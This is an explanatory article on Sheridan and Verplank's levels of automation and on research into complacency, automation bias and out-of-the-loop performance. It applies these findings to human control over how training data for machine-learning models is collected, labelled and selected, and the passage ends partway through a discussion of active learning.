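# Levels of automation in human control of training data: meaningful intervention or complacency?

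## What are the ten levels of automation, and when is human intervention real?

Levels of automation describe how a person and a computer divide a task. They range from the person doing everything to the computer doing everything and ignoring the person. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Researchers and regulators have since applied it to aircraft, cars and much else.

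The scale can also describe a newer kind of work, choosing the data a model learns from. A learned model's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules, so whoever chooses the data has some influence over how the model behaves. Under manual data control, a person directly decides which records, variables or labels the model trains on. Under automated data control, software proposes or makes those decisions, and the person approves them, audits them or is only told about them. Decades of experiments with pilots and plant operators found that people who supervise reliable machines can stop checking them. People who handle data may do the same, which would weaken the argument that manual control keeps somebody in charge.

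### From the sea floor

The 1978 report came out of MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. It was about undersea teleoperators, machines with sensors and arms that a person controls from a distance. Some were attached to a cable, while operators could communicate with the rest only by sound.

In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank calculated the delays in controlling a vehicle by sound. At about 5,000 feet, a signal takes one second to travel each way. A coarse picture of 80,000 bits takes another eight seconds to send at 10,000 bits a second. Even if the operator reacts instantly, the vehicle responds ten seconds after the camera took the picture. In a simulation, an operator with a joystick could follow a ridge on the sea floor only very slowly, taking about five minutes and 40 pictures to cover half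 the course. When Verplank added a moving symbol that marked where the vehicle should be by now, the full course took three minutes and 23 pictures. He concluded that manual control was not feasible under these delays without such an aid, but called the results preliminary because he had simulated only a very simple vehicle and one set of delays.

The other solution was to give the vehicle a computer and let it handle short stretches of work alone. Engineers call this supervisory control. A person sets the goal, instructs the computer, watches, and occasionally steps in to correct it or take over. A robot arm at the same laboratory could take a nut off a bolt this way. The operator placed the gripper on the nut once and recorded the position. The program then closed the jaws, gave the nut half a turn and pulled. It repeated these steps until the arm met no resistance, which meant the nut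 was off the bolt, and then returned control to the operator. The operator could interrupt at any time by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished two ways for a person and a computer to work together, in a passage that de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) quote in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. The person and computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. A lane-keeping system shares control when it presses gently on the steering wheel while the driver also steers. Adaptive cruise control trades control, because it manages the distance to the car in front until the driver takes it back. As de Winter and colleagues point out, people often say "shared" when they mean "traded", and this matters because the person in a traded arrangement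 spends most of the time watching.

### The ten levels

The wording below follows the list in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard. The right-hand column applies all ten levels to the same decision about which photos to delete from a phone that has run out of storage.

| Level | Who does what | The full phone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The person does everything, without help. | The owner scrolls through her photos and deletes some. |
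| 2 | The computer lays out all the options. | The phone lists every photo with its size. |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few. | The phone offers three batches: screenshots, blurred shots, duplicates. |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option. | The phone recommends the duplicates. The owner deletes them, or doesn't. |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. | The phone deletes the duplicates once the owner taps "yes". |
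| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time. | The phone deletes the duplicates at midnight unless the owner taps "cancel". |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person. | The phone deletes them and sends a notice. |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request. | The phone deletes them and keeps a log that the owner can open. |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to. | The phone deletes them and sends a notice only when its own rule calls for one. |
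| 10 | The computer acts and ignores the person. | The phone deletes them, with no notice, no log and no way to cancel. |

Other versions of the list differ at the low end. In slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on satellite ground systems, the list credited to Sheridan and Verplank has the computer already suggesting one option at level 3. At level 4, the computer selects an action and the person chooses whether to perform it.

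The biggest changes come at levels 5 and 6. Up to level 4, the computer only advises. At level 5 it acts only if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects in time. The two levels therefore differ when the person does nothing. If an owner ignores her phone for a week at level 5, she keeps all her photos, but the phone stays full. At level 6, she loses the duplicates and anything the phone mistook for a duplicate. From level 7 up, she can at best restore photos the phone has already deleted. For tasks with more uncertainty and risk, the FAA standard advises designers to go no higher than level 4, where the computer suggests an action.

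A level describes who is entitled to act, which is not always who decides. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began to use software that rated a suspect's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision, which put the arrangement at about level 4. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, reports that officers frequently followed the rating. It advises treating a system as though it were deciding alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations. Similarly, an owner who taps "yes" without looking can turn level 5 into something very close to level 6.

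### Four stages, each with its own level

A single number also doesn't show which part of a task the computer does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The phone might scan every photo without asking (gathering, high), score each one for sharpness (analysis, high), leave the choice to the owner (choosing, low) and then delete the photos she picked from all her devices at once (carrying out, high).

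The degree of automation combines level and stage. It rises when the level rises or when automation reaches a later stage. A program that analyses at level 8 but leaves the choice to a person has a lower degree of automation than one that makes the choice at level 8.

Automation in the early stages is easy to overlook because the person still seems to be deciding. If the phone's software never shows photos older than five years, the owner can choose freely among the newer ones but has no say about the rest. The European Union paper similarly argues that even when a system only recommends, the software has already selected the relevant data and drawn conclusions from them before the person sees a suggestion. Researchers still disagree about how much the levels explain, even with the stages added.

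### How supervision goes wrong

Five terms describe what can happen to a person who works alongside automation.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability and the harm from a missed error warrant. Suppose the owner approves every batch of the phone's "duplicates" unopened. She is complacent if one in fifty is the only copy of a picture, but she might be sensible if the phone were wrong once in ten million. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that it is rational to attend to other things when a system works reliably, and that a long run without bad consequences can then lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness. Diagnosing complacency therefore requires knowing the error rate and the harm an error would cause, as well as the amount of checking.

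Automation bias means accepting a machine's suggestion instead of examining the evidence oneself. The FAA standard divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where the automation fails and the person does not notice, and errors of commission, where the person follows a wrong suggestion without cross-checking it or despite contrary evidence. A driver makes an error of commission when she follows her navigation system past a "road closed" sign.

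Anchoring is a subtler effect, in which a person's judgement shifts towards a value or label they saw first, even when they do examine the case. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a computer's high risk score for a defendant along with the file. The judge reads the file, but the score draws attention to whatever in it fits a high risk. The two effects can be hard to tell apart from outside. The European Union paper cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestion was wrong. The paper classes this as automation bias, but the fall in accuracy alone does not show whether the radiologists skipped the examination or looked carefully and were still swayed by the suggestion. The remedies differ, since a doctor who skips the image needs a reason to look, while one who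 is anchored needs to record an opinion before the suggestion appears.

Situation awareness means knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what it will do next. De Winter and colleagues use the example of a parked sports car. An alert driver sees that its front wheel has turned, understands that it might pull out, and predicts that she may have to brake. Automation does not always reduce situation awareness. Drivers with a reason to stay attentive sometimes know more about the road when their car steers itself, probably because they have attention to spare.

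The out-of-the-loop problem is that people recover from a failure more slowly or less well because automation had removed them from the task. For example, a driver who must take the wheel at roadworks after letting the car steer for an hour first has to find out where the other cars are. Skill loss over the years may make the problem worse, but de Winter and colleagues found little experimental evidence for it. A proper test would need one group to give up the automation for a long time while another kept it, which is difficult to arrange.

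### How data shapes a model

A hospital with 100,000 old referral letters might want software to sort new ones into urgent and routine. Each old letter is a record, the material the model receives. Each also has a label, the answer the model should learn to give, here "urgent" or "routine". The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, ranging from a handful in small models to a trillion or more in the largest.

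Training sets those numbers. A program feeds a letter through the formula, compares the output with the label, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It then does the same with other letters, usually in small groups, many thousands of times. The quantity it drives down is the average error over all the records:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

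Here θ stands for the parameters, xᵢ for a record, yᵢ for its label, f for the model's output, ℓ for the size of the error on that record and n for the number of records. Because of the fraction at the front, each letter in a set of 100,000 carries a hundred-thousandth of the weight. One wrong label therefore usually matters little, but the same wrong label on every letter from one clinic can teach the model a rule about that clinic.

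People can therefore act on the data by adding or removing records, changing labels, or deciding which variables the model receives, such as the patient's age or the name of the clinic. Labels are expensive, so software often suggests them first and a person accepts or corrects each one, a process called pre-annotation. Reviewers can undercorrect by accepting wrong suggestions or overcorrect by rejecting right ones.

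Language models, the kind behind chatbots, begin without human labels. The record is a stretch of text and the label is simply the word, or piece of a word, that comes next, so choosing the texts is also choosing the answers. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means that they continue the training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set, such as a few thousand questions with good answers. After that come preference judgements. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and a second model learns to give each answer a score, r, that accounts for the picks. A common assumption is

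P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of 2 points means that people pick A about 88 per cent of the time. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. If the people who judge tend to favour long answers, length goes into the score, whether or not anybody wanted it there.

Developers test whether a model has learned anything useful by setting some records aside before training, called the held-out test set, and measuring the model's accuracy on them afterwards. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training records, but not against faults that the test set shares with the training data. If a clerk labelled all of one clinic's letters "routine" by mistake, and the developers drew the test letters from the same pile, a model that repeats the mistake will score well.

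### When an intervention counts

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk, and they identify four conditions a person needs to meet to serve that purpose. She has causal power if she can establish "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world"; a stop button that does not work gives her only what they call a pseudo-option. She has epistemic access if she has sufficient, though not perfect, knowledge of the decision she faces, including what her possible interventions would do. She has self-control if she can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which she may be unable to do if she is tired or her job is so dull that her mind wanders. She has fitting intentions if she wants to do what the role is for. A recruiter whose task is also to keep the hiring fair may fail this last condition without any malice, because the fair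 choice is not always the candidate who looks strongest on paper.

On their account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has the right intentions. All four conditions can be met to different degrees. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects them to how employers design the job, since a stimulating task helps people keep their attention and a satisfying one makes good intentions more likely, though no design will stop somebody who means harm. People also seem to feel it when a condition is missing. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than those who had a meaningful choice. How responsible people feel is only indirect evidence of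 how well they oversee.

These conditions need some adaptation to apply to training data. Sterz and colleagues describe a person who supervises a system, and they expressly exclude engineering decisions from oversight. The European Union paper focuses on the moment just before a decision takes effect, which it considers the most consequential. Someone who edits training data works weeks or months earlier, on a system that may not exist yet, and never sees the decision that the edit is supposed to change.

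The change must also reach the model's behaviour. Strictly, causal power already includes this condition, but it should be checked separately because the effect of a correction is hard to see. An operator who presses a stop button finds out at once whether the machine has stopped. A corrected label passes through an average over n records and a long optimisation, and the database shows the correction whether or not the model has learned anything from it. An intervention is therefore meaningful when a person can notice a fault, has the knowledge, time, motive and authority to act on it, and the act changes the model as intended. One can measure how well reviewers notice faults by seeding the items under review with known errors and counting how many they catch.

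Formal authority satisfies very little of this. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much help they got. Advisers had the right to override the algorithm, but according to the European Union paper, they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when or how to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared questions from their superiors. An adviser in such an office formally had control, but even if she saw that a client was in the wrong category, she might lack the time to make the case or a good reason to risk annoying her manager.

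The hospital's reviewer could fail even if she were better placed than that. Suppose the mislabelled clinic accounts for 1,000 of the 100,000 letters, all of them urgent and all labelled "routine". She notices and understands the fault, has a free afternoon and permission to change any label, and corrects the 40 letters in her queue. The other 960 still train the model to mark the clinic's urgent letters as routine, and they outnumber her corrections 24 to one. The model will most likely keep making that mistake, which will count as correct on a test set with the same fault. To learn whether her corrections made any difference, the hospital would have to train the model with and without them, then compare the two versions on letters from that clinic that someone had labelled afresh.

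## What do cockpit, plant and laboratory studies show about complacency?

Automation usually takes over the routine part of a job and leaves people the rare, hard cases, while depriving them of the practice they would need to handle those cases. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about process plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*, and much of the later research on complacency tests some part of it. She argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving operators to do whatever the designer could not automate and to monitor the rest.

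An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with very few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly at the new value. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner. She will also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and routine actions no longer work. Her knowledge of the plant fades too. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. De Winter and colleagues noted that experiments have done little to confirm such long-term losses.

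Operators lose their knowledge of what the process is currently doing much faster. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over from a computer within seconds doesn't have that knowledge, however skilled she is.

Laboratory studies going back to 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Bainbridge concluded that an alarm must do this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats wrongly set. Kaber and Endsley recount in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* that the crew relied on a warning system that did not work, and that only one person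 on board survived the crash.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In another case that Kaber and Endsley describe, the autopilot of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific compensated for a gradually failing engine until it no longer could. The pilot had not known that the engine was failing. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control just above the sea.

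To Bainbridge, the strangest thing about human monitoring is that a company installs a computer because it decides better than a person, then asks a person to check its decisions. The person cannot follow the computer's reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Running a process by hand helps operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they use, but Bainbridge thought they might be just as poor as any monitor at noticing changes in the others. She suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or time in a simulator where that is impractical. She also suspected that the most successful systems would require the most operator training, because operators so rarely have to step in.

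Baxter and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, revisited Bainbridge's list of ironies using case studies from three fields. They found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### Watching a machine that seldom fails

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. They had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some participants and switched between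 the two every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Some people in the constant group had automation that was consistently poor, so a long record of success cannot be the whole explanation, and the constancy itself seems to have mattered too.

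When monitoring was their only task, participants caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability changed. They missed failures when they were busy, which doesn't fit the familiar image of a supervisor who drifts off from boredom. However, the sessions lasted only 30 minutes, about as long as Bainbridge thought anybody could keep watching, so the experiment provides little evidence about how an undistracted monitor would perform in the third hour of a shift.

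Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) built a general account on findings like these in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. If a pilot stops steering, the aircraft visibly drifts within seconds, but if she stops watching the automation, nothing happens until it fails, which may take hours. Her attention therefore moves towards the tasks where neglect has immediate consequences. Parasuraman and Manzey also attribute automation bias partly to attention, because a person can have contrary evidence in front of her and still not take it in.

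They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. Handing control back to the operator from time to time looks more promising. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer simulation in which this can prevent complacency. Bainbridge similarly suggested a short period of manual work in each shift. The simulation also fits the 1993 result that people stayed alert if the automation's behaviour kept changing. But Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep people alert, because the operator would stop trusting it.

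### When is it sensible not to check?

Missing a failure does not prove that an operator was complacent. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people watch instruments, pointed out that an operator with several dials and a sensible schedule for checking them will sometimes be looking at the wrong one. To demonstrate complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often an ideal monitor would look and then show that the participant looked less often. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people missed more failures when the automation was steady, but measuring misses does not establish whether the participants divided their attention badly or just had too much to do.

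A simple rule gives the standard of comparison. A check pays when

p × L > c

where p is the probability of a fault, L the loss if nobody catches it and c the cost of checking. Suppose that verifying a reading by hand takes £5 of an operator's time and a missed fault costs £10,000. The check pays if there is a fault in more than one reading in 2,000. With one fault in 500 readings, each check saves £20 on average and is well worth making. With one in 10,000 it saves £1, and an operator who skips it is using her time well.

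Real checks miss some faults. If d is the share of faults that a check catches, the condition becomes p × d × L > c. An operator who catches only half the faults should start checking when faults reach one in 1,000 readings.

The rule takes p as known, which is its weak point in practice, because an operator who never checks cannot learn that faults have become more common. Some checks are therefore worth making even if each one loses money by this calculation, because they keep the estimate of p up to date. The rule also adds up costs that different people bear. The operator spends the five pounds' worth of effort, while the company or a passenger suffers the loss, so the amount of checking that is sensible for her may be far too little for them.

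Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology came closer to measuring complacency directly. They gave 24 people a simulated process plant and a decision aid that diagnosed faults and recommended responses, then recorded how much information each person looked up to verify a recommendation before accepting it. Participants looked up too little, and those who followed a wrong recommendation tended to have checked least. Participants who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked significantly more than the others, but the training did not eliminate complacency.

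The kind of failure people experience in training also matters. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, report another experiment from the same laboratory, again with 24 people and a simulated plant. During training, some participants experienced faults that the aid's alarm had missed, while the others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the misses later watched the alarm more carefully and overlooked fewer faults, but they trusted the aid's diagnoses as much as before and followed wrong ones just as often. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. With only 24 participants, the result needs replicating, but it would explain why a general warning achieves so little.

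Even people who look at every item miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, similar to X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. They had no advice from a machine and no other task, so neither trust in automation nor competition for attention can explain the difference. In the rule above, d falls along with p, so rare faults reduce the value of a check both because there are fewer to find and because the person is worse at finding them.

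### Taking over after a failure

A person who notices that automation has failed still has to do the job herself. Endsley and Kiris studied this in 1995 with an expert system that gave navigation advice and then failed. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended largely on how much control people had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely occurred because the automation had turned people from active into passive processors of information. For example, a person who approves a route doesn't have to think about it as hard as one who plans it.

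The results of Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, complicate the recommendation this suggests, which is to keep people doing as much as possible by hand. They divided a task into monitoring, working out the options, choosing one and carrying it out, and gave each part to the person, the computer or both. This produced ten modes, which are different from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. The table follows the version in Kaber and Endsley. It leaves out monitoring, which the person does alone under manual control, the computer does alone under full automation, and both do in every other mode.

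| Mode | Works out the options | Chooses | Carries out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
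| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty students took part. On their screens, boxes of different colours and sizes moved at different speeds towards a deadline in the centre. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and paid penalties for boxes that reached the deadline. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation gave up control for one minute at three random moments. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked about what was happening on it.

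Students dealt with the most boxes under action support and batch processing, where they did all the thinking and the computer helped with the execution. But batch processing, like automated decision making, let them line up boxes in advance for the computer to process. After a failure in either of these two modes, students took longer to regain control and then dealt with fewer boxes by hand. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to students concentrating on future boxes and losing track of the current ones. Students who still carried out the actions themselves recovered better than those using batch processing, who had made all the decisions but handed over the execution.

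Automating the choice had the opposite effect on awareness. Students understood the state of the task better when the computer made the choice or helped to make it. This held even under full automation and in comparison with students who did everything by hand. Choosing a strategy under time pressure probably took time away from looking at the boxes. The advantage appeared only on questions about what the situation meant, such as which boxes had priority. The modes did not differ significantly on questions about what was on the screen or what would happen next.

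Students performed worse when they worked out the options together with the computer than when either did it alone. Kaber and Endsley suspected that doing this jointly overloaded people, which makes sense, since a student has to consider the computer's proposals as well as her own. But the disadvantage depends on the measure. Students dealt with fewer boxes in the joint modes, yet one of those modes, automated decision making, was among the two in which the fewest boxes reached the deadline.

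The participants were students who played a simple game for a few minutes at a time, and control returned to them whether or not they had been paying attention. The experiment therefore measures how they recovered once control returned. It cannot show whether they would have noticed an automated system that kept running but made errors without warning.

### What 18 experiments have in common

Individual experiments of this kind often disagree. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The original papers rarely reported the size of their effects, so the team ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and again by how well people performed, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means that performance was better with every step up in automation,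 −1 means that it was worse with every step, and 0 means that there was no consistent relation.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked and worse performance after it failed. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, since taller trees fall further. Workload and awareness also tended to drop with more automation, though the workload result fell just short of statistical significance. Five experiments found that awareness fell, four found no effect and two, including Endsley and Kaber's, found that it rose.

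The losses seem to begin when automation selects an action as well as gathering or analysing information. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, more automation correlated at +0.68 with routine performance and at −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once they no longer choose the action themselves. They advise that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery matters. They also found that every increase in automation appeared to bring some extra risk after a failure, which casts doubt on the common advice that a medium degree is best.

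The figure of −0.90 is less solid than it looks. Judging by the individual results listed, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Onnasch's own laboratory in Berlin. The ranks also show only the direction of an effect, not its size, so a correlation of −0.90 could mean that people did slightly worse with each step or that they lost control completely.

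The finding is also hard to reconcile with Endsley and Kaber's experiment, in which giving up the choice did not harm awareness, and giving up the execution was what harmed recovery. "Choice" may mean different things in the two cases. Choosing the next box to eliminate takes a second and teaches a person little about the system, whereas choosing how to repair a plant requires understanding what is wrong with it, which can help when the automation fails.

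### Do the levels predict anything?

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, who had learned their task within a few hours. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argue that little can be concluded from the results about professionals in complicated workplaces. They point to the four experiments that did not use students. As automation increased, routine performance rose among airline pilots, fell among military personnel working outside their speciality, and did not change among air traffic controllers or a second military group.

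Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale control room simulator. They varied how much of the operating procedures the computer carried out, across four levels. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance and workload did not change, but situation awareness increased, with a large effect. The lumberjack effect predicts instead that more automation improves routine performance and lowers situation awareness.

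But the summary of these results gives no figure for how well operators performed manually after the automation failed, which is the part of the prediction that matters most for safety. Of the five experiments with professionals or military personnel, only the one with air traffic controllers gives this figure, and it found no effect in either direction. The evidence from realistic workplaces is too limited to support or refute the lumberjack effect.

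Wickens, Onnasch and two co-authors replied in 2020, after Jamieson and Skraaning published the full study. They argued that the study was not a proper test because it used an unsuitable form of automation, an inappropriate measure of awareness and possibly too few operators to detect an effect. They wanted more research in such settings and saw no reason yet to give up the idea.

David Kaber, whose essay started the exchange, concedes more. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, he accepts that the findings are inconsistent and that experiments should move closer to real work. He would still keep the levels because they are handy and designers have nothing better, and he hopes that finer levels will lead to better predictions. Endsley also defends the levels as a way to set out a designer's options. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that researchers have been refining such lists for 65 years.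 If the concept is faulty, they say, dividing it more finely won't help, and the lack of a replacement is a poor reason to keep it.

They also report that several airlines wrote policies around a fixed ladder of automation levels and later dropped them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer separately and in many combinations, which do not form a ladder. At a workshop on oil drilling in 2014, a speaker asked whether anybody in the audience had found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. These anecdotes are about whether the levels help people design and run equipment. Someone could reasonably reject the ladder for that purpose and still expect a higher degree of automation to make recovery harder.

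*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a system can score high or low on each. This differs from placing them at opposite ends of one line, where more automation always means less human control. An airbag has high automation and low human control because nobody has time to approve its deployment, while a piano has low automation and high human control. A surgical robot can score high on both, since it lets the surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places. Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks designers should usually aim for high levels of both when tasks are complicated and poorly understood.

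He also sees dangers at both extremes. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system that relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots did not learn how to override it. Too much human control can also be deadly, so he approves of systems that stop a train driver from taking a curve too fast.

Shneiderman supports his scheme with examples, not experiments. The scheme describes what people can do while a system works, whereas most research on complacency is about what happens when a system fails. The difference mattered in Endsley and Kaber's batch processing, where students had complete control over what to do and the computer carried all of it out. This arrangement looks much like Shneiderman's preferred combination. The students did very well until the automation stopped, and then they recovered slowly.

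Matthew Johnson and colleagues, who design robots that work with people, would ask how the person and the machine depend on each other rather than how much to automate. For each part of a task, they list who can do it and who could help, then work out what each needs to observe, predict and direct in the other. For instance, an operator who may have to take over a valve needs to see its position long before she touches it. Shneiderman rejects their view of computers as partners and insists that a computer is a tool for which people remain responsible. The two approaches could lead to similar designs, because both require the person to see what the machine is doing and be able to change it. The analysis of interdependence is more specific about which information the person needs, but it yields no general prediction, like the lumberjack effect, that an experiment could refute.

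### Partly automated cars

Cars now provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Many new cars can steer and control their speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The car industry calls this level 2, on its own scale from 0 to 5. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared level 2 driving with manual driving. Nineteen took place on real roads and 22 in simulators.

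Vasta and Biondi expressed the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Mental workload was practically the same in both kinds of driving, with a difference of 0.04. Drivers who supervised the automation looked away from the road more, by 0.51, and this held both in simulators and on real roads. They also spent more time on other activities, such as using a phone, by 0.28 overall. That increase was 0.76 in simulators, based on only three groups of drivers, and a statistically insignificant 0.11 on real roads. Vasta and Biondi also found signs that journals had published too few null results on workload and on other activities, though not on where drivers looked.

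They argue that drivers' eyes wander because supervising a car is dull, and drivers look for something to do to bring their mental effort back to a comfortable level. This would also explain why workload stays the same. It also adds to the attention account, because a driver with little to do may find her own competing tasks, whereas the experimenters assigned them in the 1993 flight simulation.

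Drivers who look away are not necessarily complacent. On an empty motorway with a reliable system, a glance at the landscape may be harmless. Guidelines from the US road safety agency, which Vasta and Biondi cite, class a task as distracting if it takes the driver's eyes off the road for more than two seconds at a time and more than 12 seconds in total. An average difference in how much drivers look away does not show how many exceed those limits. Drivers may also become less attentive with experience. In two of the studies on real roads, it was the drivers who already knew the automation who turned more to other tasks when it was on. Most experiments on complacency last an hour or two and use people who have never seen the system before, so they may underestimate how complacent people become after a year of use.

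## Where do the ten levels fall when the task is choosing training data?

A single level describes a driver supervising one car fairly well, but preparing a dataset takes a series of decisions, often made in different departments or even different companies, and each decision can have its own level. A hospital training a model to sort referral letters might let software discard damaged files without asking anyone, have a nurse label every remaining letter by hand, and then let a program set the weight of each clinic's letters.

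### Six steps

Choosing training data takes roughly six steps. Someone collects the records, for instance by exporting letters from the hospital's archive or running a crawler, a program that downloads web pages. Filtering removes duplicates, damaged files and anything else the model shouldn't learn from. Labelling attaches the answers the model should learn to give. Weighting, which developers of language models usually call mixing, sets how often each kind of record is used in training, so that 2,000 letters from a children's ward still affect the model when there are 98,000 others. Somebody then checks the dataset for faults and releases it for training.

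Zha, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence*, divide the field in a similar way and sort its methods by how much human participation each needs. They consider people essential where the aim is to align the data with human expectations, as in labelling. For other tasks, they expect automation to make the work faster and more consistent. This distinction is hard to apply to filtering. A seemingly routine rule that deletes letters of fewer than ten words would remove the letters about one clinic's most urgent patients if its doctors write only "Chest pain, please see today".

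### How the methods work

At level 1, people read each record and choose its label themselves. This is slow, but a nurse who reads every letter to label it "urgent" or "routine" may notice that a fifth of them fit neither category, and can ask for a third.

Pre-annotation is at level 5 if a letter enters the dataset only after the nurse has accepted or corrected its suggested label. If letters she never opens also enter the dataset with their suggested labels, it is closer to level 6, even though her screen looks the same.

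In active learning, the machine picks the cases and the person labels them. The nurse labels a few hundred letters, and a first model trains on those. For every remaining letter, the model then estimates how probable each label is. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DALL*, a paper on a labelling system of that name, choose the next cases partly by the margin between the two most probable labels:

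margin(x) = P(y₁ | x) − P(y₂ | x)

A letter that the model rates 52 per cent urgent and 48 per cent routine has a margin of 0.04, while one that it rates 97 per cent urgent has a margin of 0.94. The nurse labels the letters with the smallest margins, the model trains again, and the cycle repeats. She needs fewer labels to reach a given accuracy because she spends little time on letters the model already gets right.

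She controls the labels she gives but not which letters she sees. Suppose the first few hundred letters already had labels, including some from the clinic whose urgent letters a clerk had marked "routine". The model may then rate similar letters 95 per cent likely to be routine, a margin of 0.90. Active learning selects the cases a model is unsure about, so she may never see any of these letters, even if the model is wrong about them.

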